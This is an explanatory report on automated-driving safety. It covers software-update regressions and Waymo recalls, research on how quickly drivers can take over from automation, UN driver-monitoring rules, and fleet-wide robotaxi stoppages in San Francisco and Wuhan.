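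Baidu, which runs a large robotaxi service in China called Apollo Go, said in late 2025 that its cars had averaged one airbag deployment every 10 million km or so. To know whether that is better than human driving, a researcher would need the airbag deployment rate for human drivers on the same streets and crash reports that outsiders can check.

There is strong evidence, some of it from outside the company, that Waymo's cars have been safer than average drivers on city streets. There is not yet comparable evidence for its competitors. But all of Waymo's figures are averages over many versions of its software, so a bad version that ran for two months would hardly change them.

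### How an update can damage a skill

A neural network uses the same weights to respond to cyclists, lorries and traffic lights, so training that improves one response can spoil another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers. When they then trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one.

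Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old recordings with the new ones. They can also make it costly for training to change important weights. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed such a method in 2017. In simplified form, training minimises

E + c × [F₁(w₁ − v₁)² + F₂(w₂ − v₂)² + …]

E is the network's error on the new data, v₁ is the old value of a weight, and w₁ is its new value. F₁ measures how much the old skills depended on that weight, and c sets how strongly the method protects those skills. The network learns little that is new if c is too high, and loses old skills if c is too low.

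A better average score does not rule out forgetting. Suppose an old version handles 9,900 of 10,000 test situations and a new one handles 9,930. The new version may have fixed 70 of the old failures but now fail in 40 situations the old one handled. A report that gave only the totals would hide those 40 new failures.

Regression tests are meant to catch this. After every change, the developer runs the new version through the same situations as the old one and examines each new failure separately. But the tests cover only situations that somebody has thought of or recorded.

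In shadow mode, the new version calculates what it would do while the old one drives. This adds test situations that nobody chose in advance, and engineers can search the logs for moments when the two versions would act differently. A staged release, which puts the new version in a few cars first, then shows what happens when it drives, but this works well only for faults frequent enough to occur in those cars.

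### School buses and closed freeways

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused this problem before. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the red lights were still flashing.

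Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past it. Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault. No car hit anyone, so crash statistics would not have revealed the fault. NHTSA opened its investigation in October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By contrast, a mandatory crash report prompted the investigation after a Waymo car hit and injured a child near a school the following January, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

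At the time, Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. A trial release to 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would have taken 80 days on average to produce one citation. Shadow mode would have been more likely to reveal the problem, because the log would have recorded the new version's command to move while the old version kept the car stopped.

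Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and released a repair in stages between 5 and 17 November. The repair stopped the software from prioritising traffic flow over staying stopped for a school bus. On 10 December, the company formally recalled 3,067 vehicles that it had already repaired.

But the violations continued. School Bus Fleet quotes a letter from Austin's school district, which counted five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the repair. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports more violations in January, by which time the district had counted 24 in all. Delayed repairs can't explain the January violations, and Waymo had tested its software on the district's own buses in December.

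At least one of the January violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB's findings are still preliminary, but an update to the driving software alone would not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

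In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had been adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). An update caused the original fault, and the next update may well have fixed it, but it didn't stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses.

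In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the errors to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so a recent update probably didn't cause the fault. It more likely came to light as the cars drove more on freeways.

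Waymo began installing a repair on 16 June and resumed freeway trips nine days later. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It also filed a second recall over closed lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The June repair had not solved the problem, although the company reported no collisions or injuries from the later incidents.

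On the same day, Waymo filed another recall because its cars did not always stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. The recall covered all 4,488 vehicles in the driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A car had been obeying an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

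Earlier in the year, Waymo had recalled its cars because, on faster flooded roads, they could slow down but fail to stop after detecting water that might be too deep, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Supporters of both views can cite these cases. Waymo noticed the first school-bus incident itself, found the cause within weeks and repaired every car before an authority would probably have finished a review. But the August release passed Waymo's own tests, and the company's repairs for school buses and freeways did not end the violations. An independent examiner checking the repairs might have found this out before the cars returned to the freeway.

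### Warning signs before a crash

If crashes are too rare to compare two versions, regulators need to measure something more frequent. Safety specialists distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading indicators, such as near misses and risky driving. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the European Commission's October 2026 results from testing leading indicators on SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers in their own cars. As described earlier, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving slightly better than time to collision did.

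The distance measure's score of 0.883 would allow an alarm that goes off in 80% of crashes and in 20% of ordinary stretches of driving. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, then over 100,000 stretches the alarm would go off falsely about 20,000 times and have an 80% chance of catching the one crash. A single alarm would therefore be almost useless as a warning, because only about one in 25,000 would precede a crash.

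The total number of alarms is much more useful. If the old version sets off 20,000 alarms and the new one 21,000 over the same number of stretches, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, which would rarely change the total by more than about 300. A large fleet could collect that much data quickly, long before it had enough crashes to compare.

The regulator would still have to find out whether more alarms mean more danger. A new version might follow other cars more closely but brake sooner, so alarms would increase while crashes fell. The Commission can't answer this question from its data on human drivers, but it plans to extend the analysis to more datasets and to data from the field.

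Neither the distance ahead nor the time to collision would have revealed the school-bus fault, because a car that drives past a stopped bus on an open road may have nothing in front of it. To detect such faults, regulators would also have to count traffic violations, which would require the vehicles' own data or cameras like those on Austin's school buses.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

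Companies could start by publishing miles, crashes and traffic violations separately for each version. Researchers now mostly see fleet averages, so only the companies are able to know how often an update makes driving worse. Figures by version would let researchers estimate this too. Reviewing every update would be hard to justify if one in 500 made driving worse, but the case for requiring approval would be much stronger if one in 20 did.

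Researchers could test whether outside examiners are better than companies at finding bad versions by giving them pairs of past releases, including some that the company later had to repair, without revealing which were which. If the examiners picked out Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 and others like it, that would support approval of each version. If they missed most of them, authorities would do better to assign their limited staff to audits and monitoring.

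An authority could similarly test auditors by asking a company to plant known faults in a test copy of its software, without telling the staff who check new releases, and then counting how many faults those staff catch. The faults would have to resemble real ones. A car that waits correctly for a school bus but then moves off ten seconds too early is harder to catch than one that runs red lights.

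The last piece of evidence would come from comparing cars on the road. For updates that aren't urgent, a company could choose at random which cars receive the new version first and keep the rest on the old one for a few weeks. Both groups would drive in the same weather and during the same school terms, so a difference in near misses or violations would probably be due to the software. Companies that already release updates in stages would only need to choose the cars at random and let someone outside the company see the results.

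## Can people still take over when the system does most of the driving?

If nobody can prove before release that a new version drives safely, a person who notices its mistakes and takes over in time would be a valuable safeguard. Automated driving up to level 3 relies on such a person. If people can't do this, holding them responsible determines who is blamed but doesn't make driving any safer.

Doubts about whether people can take over from an automated system are older than automated cars. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about operators in process industries such as chemicals. It argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies nobody foresaw. The operator then has to handle the hardest moments after losing everyday practice.

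An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may perform like a beginner when taking over, at a moment that calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were still relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

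Operators also need to know what has been happening. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over manual control, to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act within seconds has to decide with very little information. People also have a limited ability to keep watch. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Having them keep a log doesn't help, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

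Bainbridge's remedies depend on the process. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. In other cases operators need regular practice, and those running the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the fewest chances to learn on the job. A car has an advantage over an aircraft because it can usually stop, but its operators are members of the public who receive no retraining.

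### Drivers who are supposed to watch the road

Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS and MIT tested how well people supervise driver assistance. They lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for a month, and gave half of them a Volvo that could steer as well as control its speed. After a month with that system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. Ten drivers is a very small sample, but the change suggests that drivers look more attentive in hour-long experiments than they will be later.

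IIHS later followed 14 people who together drove about 12,000 miles in a Tesla with Autopilot. The car warned them to pay attention 3,858 times, or about once every three miles. They usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the steering wheel, and soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated. The warnings may have trained them to supervise the car, or only to nudge the wheel.

Some regular users don't think of themselves as supervisors. In an IIHS survey of about 600 owners, published in 2022, 53% of those with GM's Super Cruise and 42% of those with Autopilot said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Marketing and design could explain part of the gap, though buyers of these brands may also differ in other ways. When IIHS first rated how well such systems guard against misuse, it rated Super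 Cruise and one version of ProPILOT Assist "marginal" and systems from Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Ford and several others "poor", according to Claims Journal.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on, and reported in April 2024 that 467 were relevant to its investigation. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. George McGee's crash in Key Largo fits this description. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen driver warnings, but crashes continued in cars with the new software, and NHTSA opened another inquiry.

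Such investigations can't show how often supervision fails, because nobody reports the trips on which a driver corrected the system in time. Insurance claims and police records cover all drivers, attentive or not. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, found lower insurance losses in an early analysis of Nissans with ProPILOT Assist. But it warned that crediting the lane-centring function "may be premature", partly because earlier lane departure systems had not consistently reduced losses.

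The safety effect of partial automation is hard to isolate because cars that have it usually also have automatic emergency braking and other crash-avoidance features. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) tested whether partial automation reduced rear-end and lane-departure crashes beyond what those features achieved. The study covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, and concentrated on motorways and similar roads, for which the makers had designed the systems. It found no convincing additional benefit. David Harkey, the president of IIHS (2024), compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats".

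By contrast, crash-avoidance features do reduce claims. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, which compared six bundles of features and four stand-alone systems. Claims fell, and the benefits grew as Mazda combined and updated the features. Emergency braking intervenes when a human driver fails, whereas partial automation relies on people to intervene when the system fails, which they do less well than driving.

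The lack of a benefit doesn't prove that partial automation is harmful. Steadier steering may prevent about as many crashes as inattention causes. The cars in Cicchino's study are also much simpler than the best systems of 2026. A newer system makes fewer mistakes but gives its driver less reason to watch, and data from the older cars can't show which effect will be larger.

### How long a takeover takes

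Many experiments have tested how quickly a fallback user responds when a level 3 system issues a takeover request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

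Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which shows more directly what makes people slower:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Having eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds longer |
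| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |

A driver watching a film on the car's screen can respond almost as fast as one doing nothing, while a driver holding a phone has to put it down first. Age had no consistent effect on response time. Drivers who were given more time to take over took longer, presumably because they used it to look around, so a fast takeover is not necessarily a good one.

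At 120 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds. Even if that sounds manageable, a safeguard also has to work for people who are slow to take over. Martens and Zhang (2020) stress in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some people took much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions come from these outliers.

In one experiment reviewed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), Moritz Körber and colleagues gave drivers 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle at 120 km/h. In dense traffic, young drivers with nothing else to do needed 3.52 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17. A car at that speed travels 233 metres in 7 seconds and needs 69 metres to stop under hard braking (8 m/s²), so a driver who wants to stop before the obstacle must start braking within 4.9 seconds. If takeover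 times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in nine would brake too late to stop in time, though some of them could still steer around the obstacle or hit it more slowly.

Seven seconds is nevertheless a common choice in experiments. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on speed, traffic and what the researchers counted as success. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The review treats the necessary warning time as a sum:

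warning time = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for steering or braking after the driver's first deliberate action. In the studies that allowed a calculation, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond and the recommended buffer averaged 6 seconds, so most of the warning time should come after the driver has responded. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict how long each driver will need and adapt the warning. That would help with a motorway exit several kilometres ahead, but a car can't give 15 seconds' notice of a lorry tyre that it detects 5 seconds away.

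### How well people drive afterwards

A driver who steers or brakes soon after a request to take over may not yet understand the traffic. Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found in a simulator that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Drivers given little warning tend to act sooner but worse, for example by braking or swerving too hard.

Researchers usually judge the quality of a takeover by the hardest braking and steering, how far the car strays from its path, and the minimum time to collision (how long the car would have taken to hit something at its current speed). Liang and colleagues found no generally accepted standard. One research group took a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but another objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

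*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites several studies in which drivers who knew more about their surroundings did not always take over better. In one, greater awareness did not always shorten takeovers, especially in complex situations. In another, awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk or on the driver's path, whereas mental stress made both worse. The paper concludes that spare mental capacity may matter more than awareness. Spare capacity is much harder to detect with a camera than whether a driver is looking at the road.

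The experiments probably overestimate how well drivers take over. Of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, only five used real cars. In a simulator nobody can get hurt, which may make people careless, but participants also know that something is going to happen. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which each participant took over nine times at 100 km/h with 7 seconds' warning. Every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. A memory task distracted the participants, but they had no time to become drowsy or to forget that they might have to drive. Someone on a real motorway could go months without a request and then receive one after watching films for two hours.

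Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in test vehicles, reported by four manufacturers, with an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were mostly company employees whose job was to watch the vehicle, so their times are little help in predicting how quickly an owner who bought the system in order to stop watching would take over.

### When the only humans are somewhere else

At level 4, slow takeovers by people inside the vehicle are no longer a problem. Only remote support staff can still step in during a trip. They may watch a fleet, respond to a vehicle's requests for help or, in some services, drive it. Bainbridge's problem is worse for them because they may know nothing about the previous ten minutes and they see the situation only through the car's cameras. They can make mistakes even when they have only one question to answer, as happened when a remote assistant gave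 a Waymo car wrong information about a school bus.

A remote person can therefore help a stopped or slow vehicle but is unlikely to prevent a crash two seconds away, which the vehicle has to handle alone. An advisory role is also more realistic than a supervisory one, because the remote assistant answers questions and doesn't have to stay alert for a fault that may never occur.

### What happens to driving skills over the years

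There is much less evidence that automation will make people forget how to drive than that it will make them stop watching the road. Researchers have measured some short-term effects in drivers. Reagan's volunteers became less attentive within weeks. In simulator experiments, Eva-Maria Skottke and colleagues found that people who had travelled in an automated convoy followed other cars more closely when they drove themselves again. This is a change of habit and may wear off. In the meta-analysis, people took over faster the second time, which shows that even one rehearsal helps, but not how long the benefit lasts.

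None of these experiments tested how several years of automated driving change a person's ability to drive. Few people have had access to a level 3 system for long enough, and the early systems covered only a small part of anyone's driving.

The main evidence on lasting skill loss comes from pilots. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and noticing a failed instrument. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots.

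If drivers resemble pilots, they will remember how to steer and brake but become worse at anticipating, for instance, that a child may follow a ball into the road. This is an inference, and drivers could do better or worse than pilots. They could do better because most adults have driven for thousands of hours and a car is simpler to control than an airliner. But airlines retrain and test their pilots regularly, and pilots at cruising height often have minutes to work out what is wrong, with a second pilot beside them to help.

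New drivers have no established skills to rely on. Their crash rates fall steeply during their first months on the road, as they learn to recognise hazards. Someone who passes the test at 18 and lets the car do 90% of the driving may take ten times as long to gain the same experience. Bainbridge's warning about later generations of operators applies most directly to these new drivers, and a study of experienced drivers would not cover them.

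### Driver monitoring under UN Regulation No. 171

Regulators have responded to inattention by requiring cars to monitor their drivers. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets rules for approving level 2 systems. It keeps the driver responsible throughout, although it acknowledges that the better a system works, the more drivers will trust it and the less closely they will supervise it.

In the original version, the car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, it must prompt a driver whose hands are off the wheel to put them back after 5 seconds, or after up to 10 seconds if the driver is looking at the road. A driver who looks away for 5 seconds gets a warning, which must become more insistent within another 3 seconds. At most 5 seconds later, the car must alert the driver to take control. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop no later than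 10 seconds after the first escalated warning.

So a driver who looks away and never looks back could travel for 18 seconds before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, that is 650 metres, including 180 metres before the first warning. Looking back at the road can end the warning if the glance is long enough for the situation, and at least a fifth of a second. Manufacturers must also have a way to deal with repeated short looks away, and must lock the system for the rest of the trip if it has begun a safe stop more than once.

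These rules should catch a driver who is texting or asleep, but they are much less likely to catch one who is looking at the road but thinking about work. UNECE concedes that monitoring cannot yet directly assess this kind of disengagement.

Newer amendments rely even more on the driver's eyes. The UN adopted them in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). They allow hands-off driving on motorways and let cars begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, but drivers must keep their hands on the wheel on other roads, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). The ETSC, which campaigns for road safety, objects that drivers keep full legal responsibility while becoming passive supervisors. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's delegate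 welcomed the better monitoring but feared that the new freedoms would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. A separate proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars approved under the previous series of amendments omit requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

Hands-free driving isn't necessarily dangerous if the driver is really watching the road. But steering gives a driver something to do, and hands already on the wheel save time when the system fails. ETSC also points out that Europe has no central agency to collect and investigate crashes involving these systems, so Europe may be slow to find out whether allowing hands-free driving was a mistake.

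### Handing back control

For automated driving systems, the question is what the car should do while the person gets ready to take over. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed amendments to the two new UN rules (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Under these proposals, a request to take over would combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and would continue until the handover succeeded or the car cancelled it. If the person didn't respond as expected, the signals would become stronger or more frequent. The car would keep driving safely in the meantime, and would gradually reduce its own steering and braking as the person took over. If reducing its control made the car unsafe, it could increase it again.

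The proposals also define more carefully when a person is ready to take over. The person would have to sit in a position to operate the controls, look at the relevant parts of the scene and respond appropriately to the transfer. Touching the steering wheel would no longer be enough. This fits the takeover research, which finds that putting one's hands on the wheel is mostly a reflex and gives little evidence of understanding. The new test would still not measure spare mental capacity, although an appropriate response shows that the person has at least some.

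If time ran out before the person was ready, the car would cancel the handover and come to a safe stop. If there was too little time to attempt a handover, it would go straight to the safe stop. If the person had asked to drive but was not ready, the car could instead keep driving. One class of system would not begin a handover at the user's request unless it had assessed the person as available. This restricts the user's right to overrule the vehicle, but that is reasonable when the user has, for example, just woken up.

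Another amendment would automatically suspend films, games and similar activities when the handover began. It would apply only to activities that the vehicle provides or enables, so it wouldn't affect a phone in the driver's hand. The amendment is sensible, but it deals with the smaller part of the problem, because handheld devices delay people in taking over much more than fixed screens do.

The safe stop is the most important of these proposals. If 5% of people fail to respond in time and the car has no other safeguard, 50 of every 1,000 requests end in danger. If the car can stop itself safely in 99% of those cases, the expected rate falls to one in every 2,000 requests. The true rate would be higher if the same sudden event could prevent both the person from responding and the car from stopping safely, but halving the number of people who respond too late would still achieve far less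 than adding a reliable safe stop.

So far these are only proposals. The UN group responsible for the next phase first meets on 7 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's work items include the activation of automated driving and the return of control to the fallback user.

### Should manufacturers skip level 3?

Some engineers concluded long ago that nobody should build a level 3 car, which lets people look away but sometimes needs them to take over. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said in 2017 that Google had filmed employees testing a motorway system several years earlier. Some had slept, put on make-up or used their phones at speed, although they were supposed to supervise. Google dropped the system and worked on cars that need no driver. Ford and Volvo also said they planned to skip level 3. In Britain, a House of Lords committee wrote in 2017 that the risks of level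 3 might be too great to tolerate.

However, Google's employees were misusing a system they had to supervise, so their behaviour is at least as strong an argument against level 2 as against level 3. A level 3 driver who watches a film, by contrast, is doing what the manufacturer allows. If regulators banned level 3 but permitted hands-off driver assistance, manufacturers would have a reason to sell cars that do almost all the driving but leave the customer responsible for every mistake.

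The market may be moving away from level 3 without a ban. In January 2026, Mercedes reportedly left its level 3 system out of the revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. It concentrated instead on advanced driver assistance, which is cheaper to build and legally safer for the company.

Level 3 can also be fairly safe in the right conditions. In a slow motorway jam, a car needs little distance to stop, and other drivers expect stationary traffic. UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule on automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before the car begins to stop itself, and requires the system to handle sudden dangers without waiting for help. The more a level 3 car can handle without help, the closer it comes to level 4, where the person takes over to continue the journey and the safety of people around the car no longer depends on that takeover.

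A better rule than skipping level 3 would therefore be to approve it only where the car can stop safely if nobody responds. That would exclude a system that drives well at 130 km/h but has no safe way to leave the fast lane. The slow, limited systems would stay on the market, and manufacturers could extend them as their safe stops improved. The same reasoning suggests being more suspicious of advanced level 2 systems, whose drivers have to catch mistakes that the car doesn't detect.

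### A study that would settle the question

A useful study would have to last for years and ask drivers to take over after they had stopped expecting it. Manufacturers can switch functions on and off remotely, so researchers could randomly assign owners of the same new model to have either automated driving or only crash-avoidance features. Random assignment matters because people who buy automation may have been less attentive drivers to begin with.

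After one, three and five years, participants would come to a closed track for what they believed was a routine trip. After driving for about an hour, the automation would signal them to take over shortly before the car reached a soft obstacle. The control group would use the automation only on that trip. Researchers would record how long people took to take control, whether they avoided the obstacle and how well they drove in the following minute. They would also test everyone in ordinary manual driving, including hazards that require anticipation, to distinguish a loss of skill from surprise.

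The study could surprise each person only once, because people take over a second faster after they have done it once. It would therefore need new participants for every test date. It would need about 700 people per group on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failed takeovers from 10% to 15%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Two groups tested on three dates would require about 4,200 people, before allowing for dropouts. A third group, which had the automation but drove manually for an hour a week, would raise that to about 6,300. Each group should include enough new drivers for researchers to analyse them separately.

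If the first two groups performed equally well after five years, regulators could count on the fallback user as a safeguard. If only the group with weekly practice kept up, regulators would have a reason to require practice and an idea of how much. If practice made no difference either, lawmakers should stop relying on people to take over at short notice.

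## What happens when a whole fleet fails or is interfered with?

A fault in shared software can affect every car in a fleet at the same time, whereas a human driver who reacts too late endangers only the people near one car. A robotaxi also has nobody on board to drive it out of the way.

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of stalling because of its own fault, such as a dirty sensor. About one car stalls each day, and ten or more stall on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose the only possible fault is one that all the cars share, and it has a 0.1% chance per day of appearing. The average is still one stalled car per day, but now all 1,000 cars stall at once, on average about once every 1,000 days. If ten recovery crews each clear two cars an hour, they need 50 hours to clear the streets.

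Real fleets have both kinds of failure. Nuclear engineers, who worry that one cause could disable all of a plant's backup pumps, use the letter β (beta) for the share of failures that come from a common cause. If p is the chance that any given car fails on a given day, then

chance that the whole fleet stops that day = β × p

With p at 0.1%, the whole fleet would stop about once every 27 years if β is 10%, and about once every 270 years if β is 1%. An average of one car a day stalls in both cases, so a company's average reliability is almost useless for predicting how often its whole fleet will stop.

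Newer cars have more in common with each other. Older cars may have over 100 separate control units, but the software-defined vehicles that Liotou and colleagues describe run most functions from a central computer, so a bad update can do more damage. Robotaxis also share resources outside the vehicle, including mobile networks, traffic signals and remote support staff, and these played a larger part than driving software in the biggest stoppages so far.

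### San Francisco in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly one-third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark and mobile networks failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, about two per car, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), a city filing to a state regulator. After 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on, but staff or emergency crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

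Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But so many cars requested confirmation at once that some had to wait in the road for an answer. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, quoted in IMPO's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage*, called this an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a fault in the cars' software. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. An article from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that staff may have to move certain cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

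SFMTA reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Firefighters at the substation had to move a third Waymo before more crews could get in. Stalled cars also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

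The blackout would have disrupted the city even without robotaxis, and SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the robotaxis' effect from the blackout's. City workers were also too busy to record every stalled car, so the agency's figures are probably too low. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but cars that accept no new passengers can still block a street, and most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m.

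San Francisco had a smaller stoppage on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Nobody was hurt. The cars had similar batteries and were in the same traffic jam, so the stoppage could happen without a software fault or a lost connection.

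### Wuhan without the cloud

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began to stop on roads in Wuhan, central China, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) estimates that 80 to 100 cars stopped, while a traffic officer quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) said at least 100 did. Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so about nine in ten apparently kept running.

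凤凰网 reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safe stop. But they stopped where they were, some on busy ring roads, and several drivers ran into them from behind. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before police came, because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought any useful help. Another reached customer service, was told there was a network fault, opened the door and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Police reported no injuries.

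FintecDaily reports that by early September, Baidu had still not published the cause of the stoppage or the details of its repairs, so outsiders cannot tell why some cars stopped and others didn't, or whether the same thing could happen in another city.

Baidu suspended the service the next day and resumed it in only three districts around the beginning of August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The failure also affected other companies. China stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), and allowed them again in July, San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Wang (2026) suggests in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that operators may find failures like this harder to deal with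 than isolated accidents.

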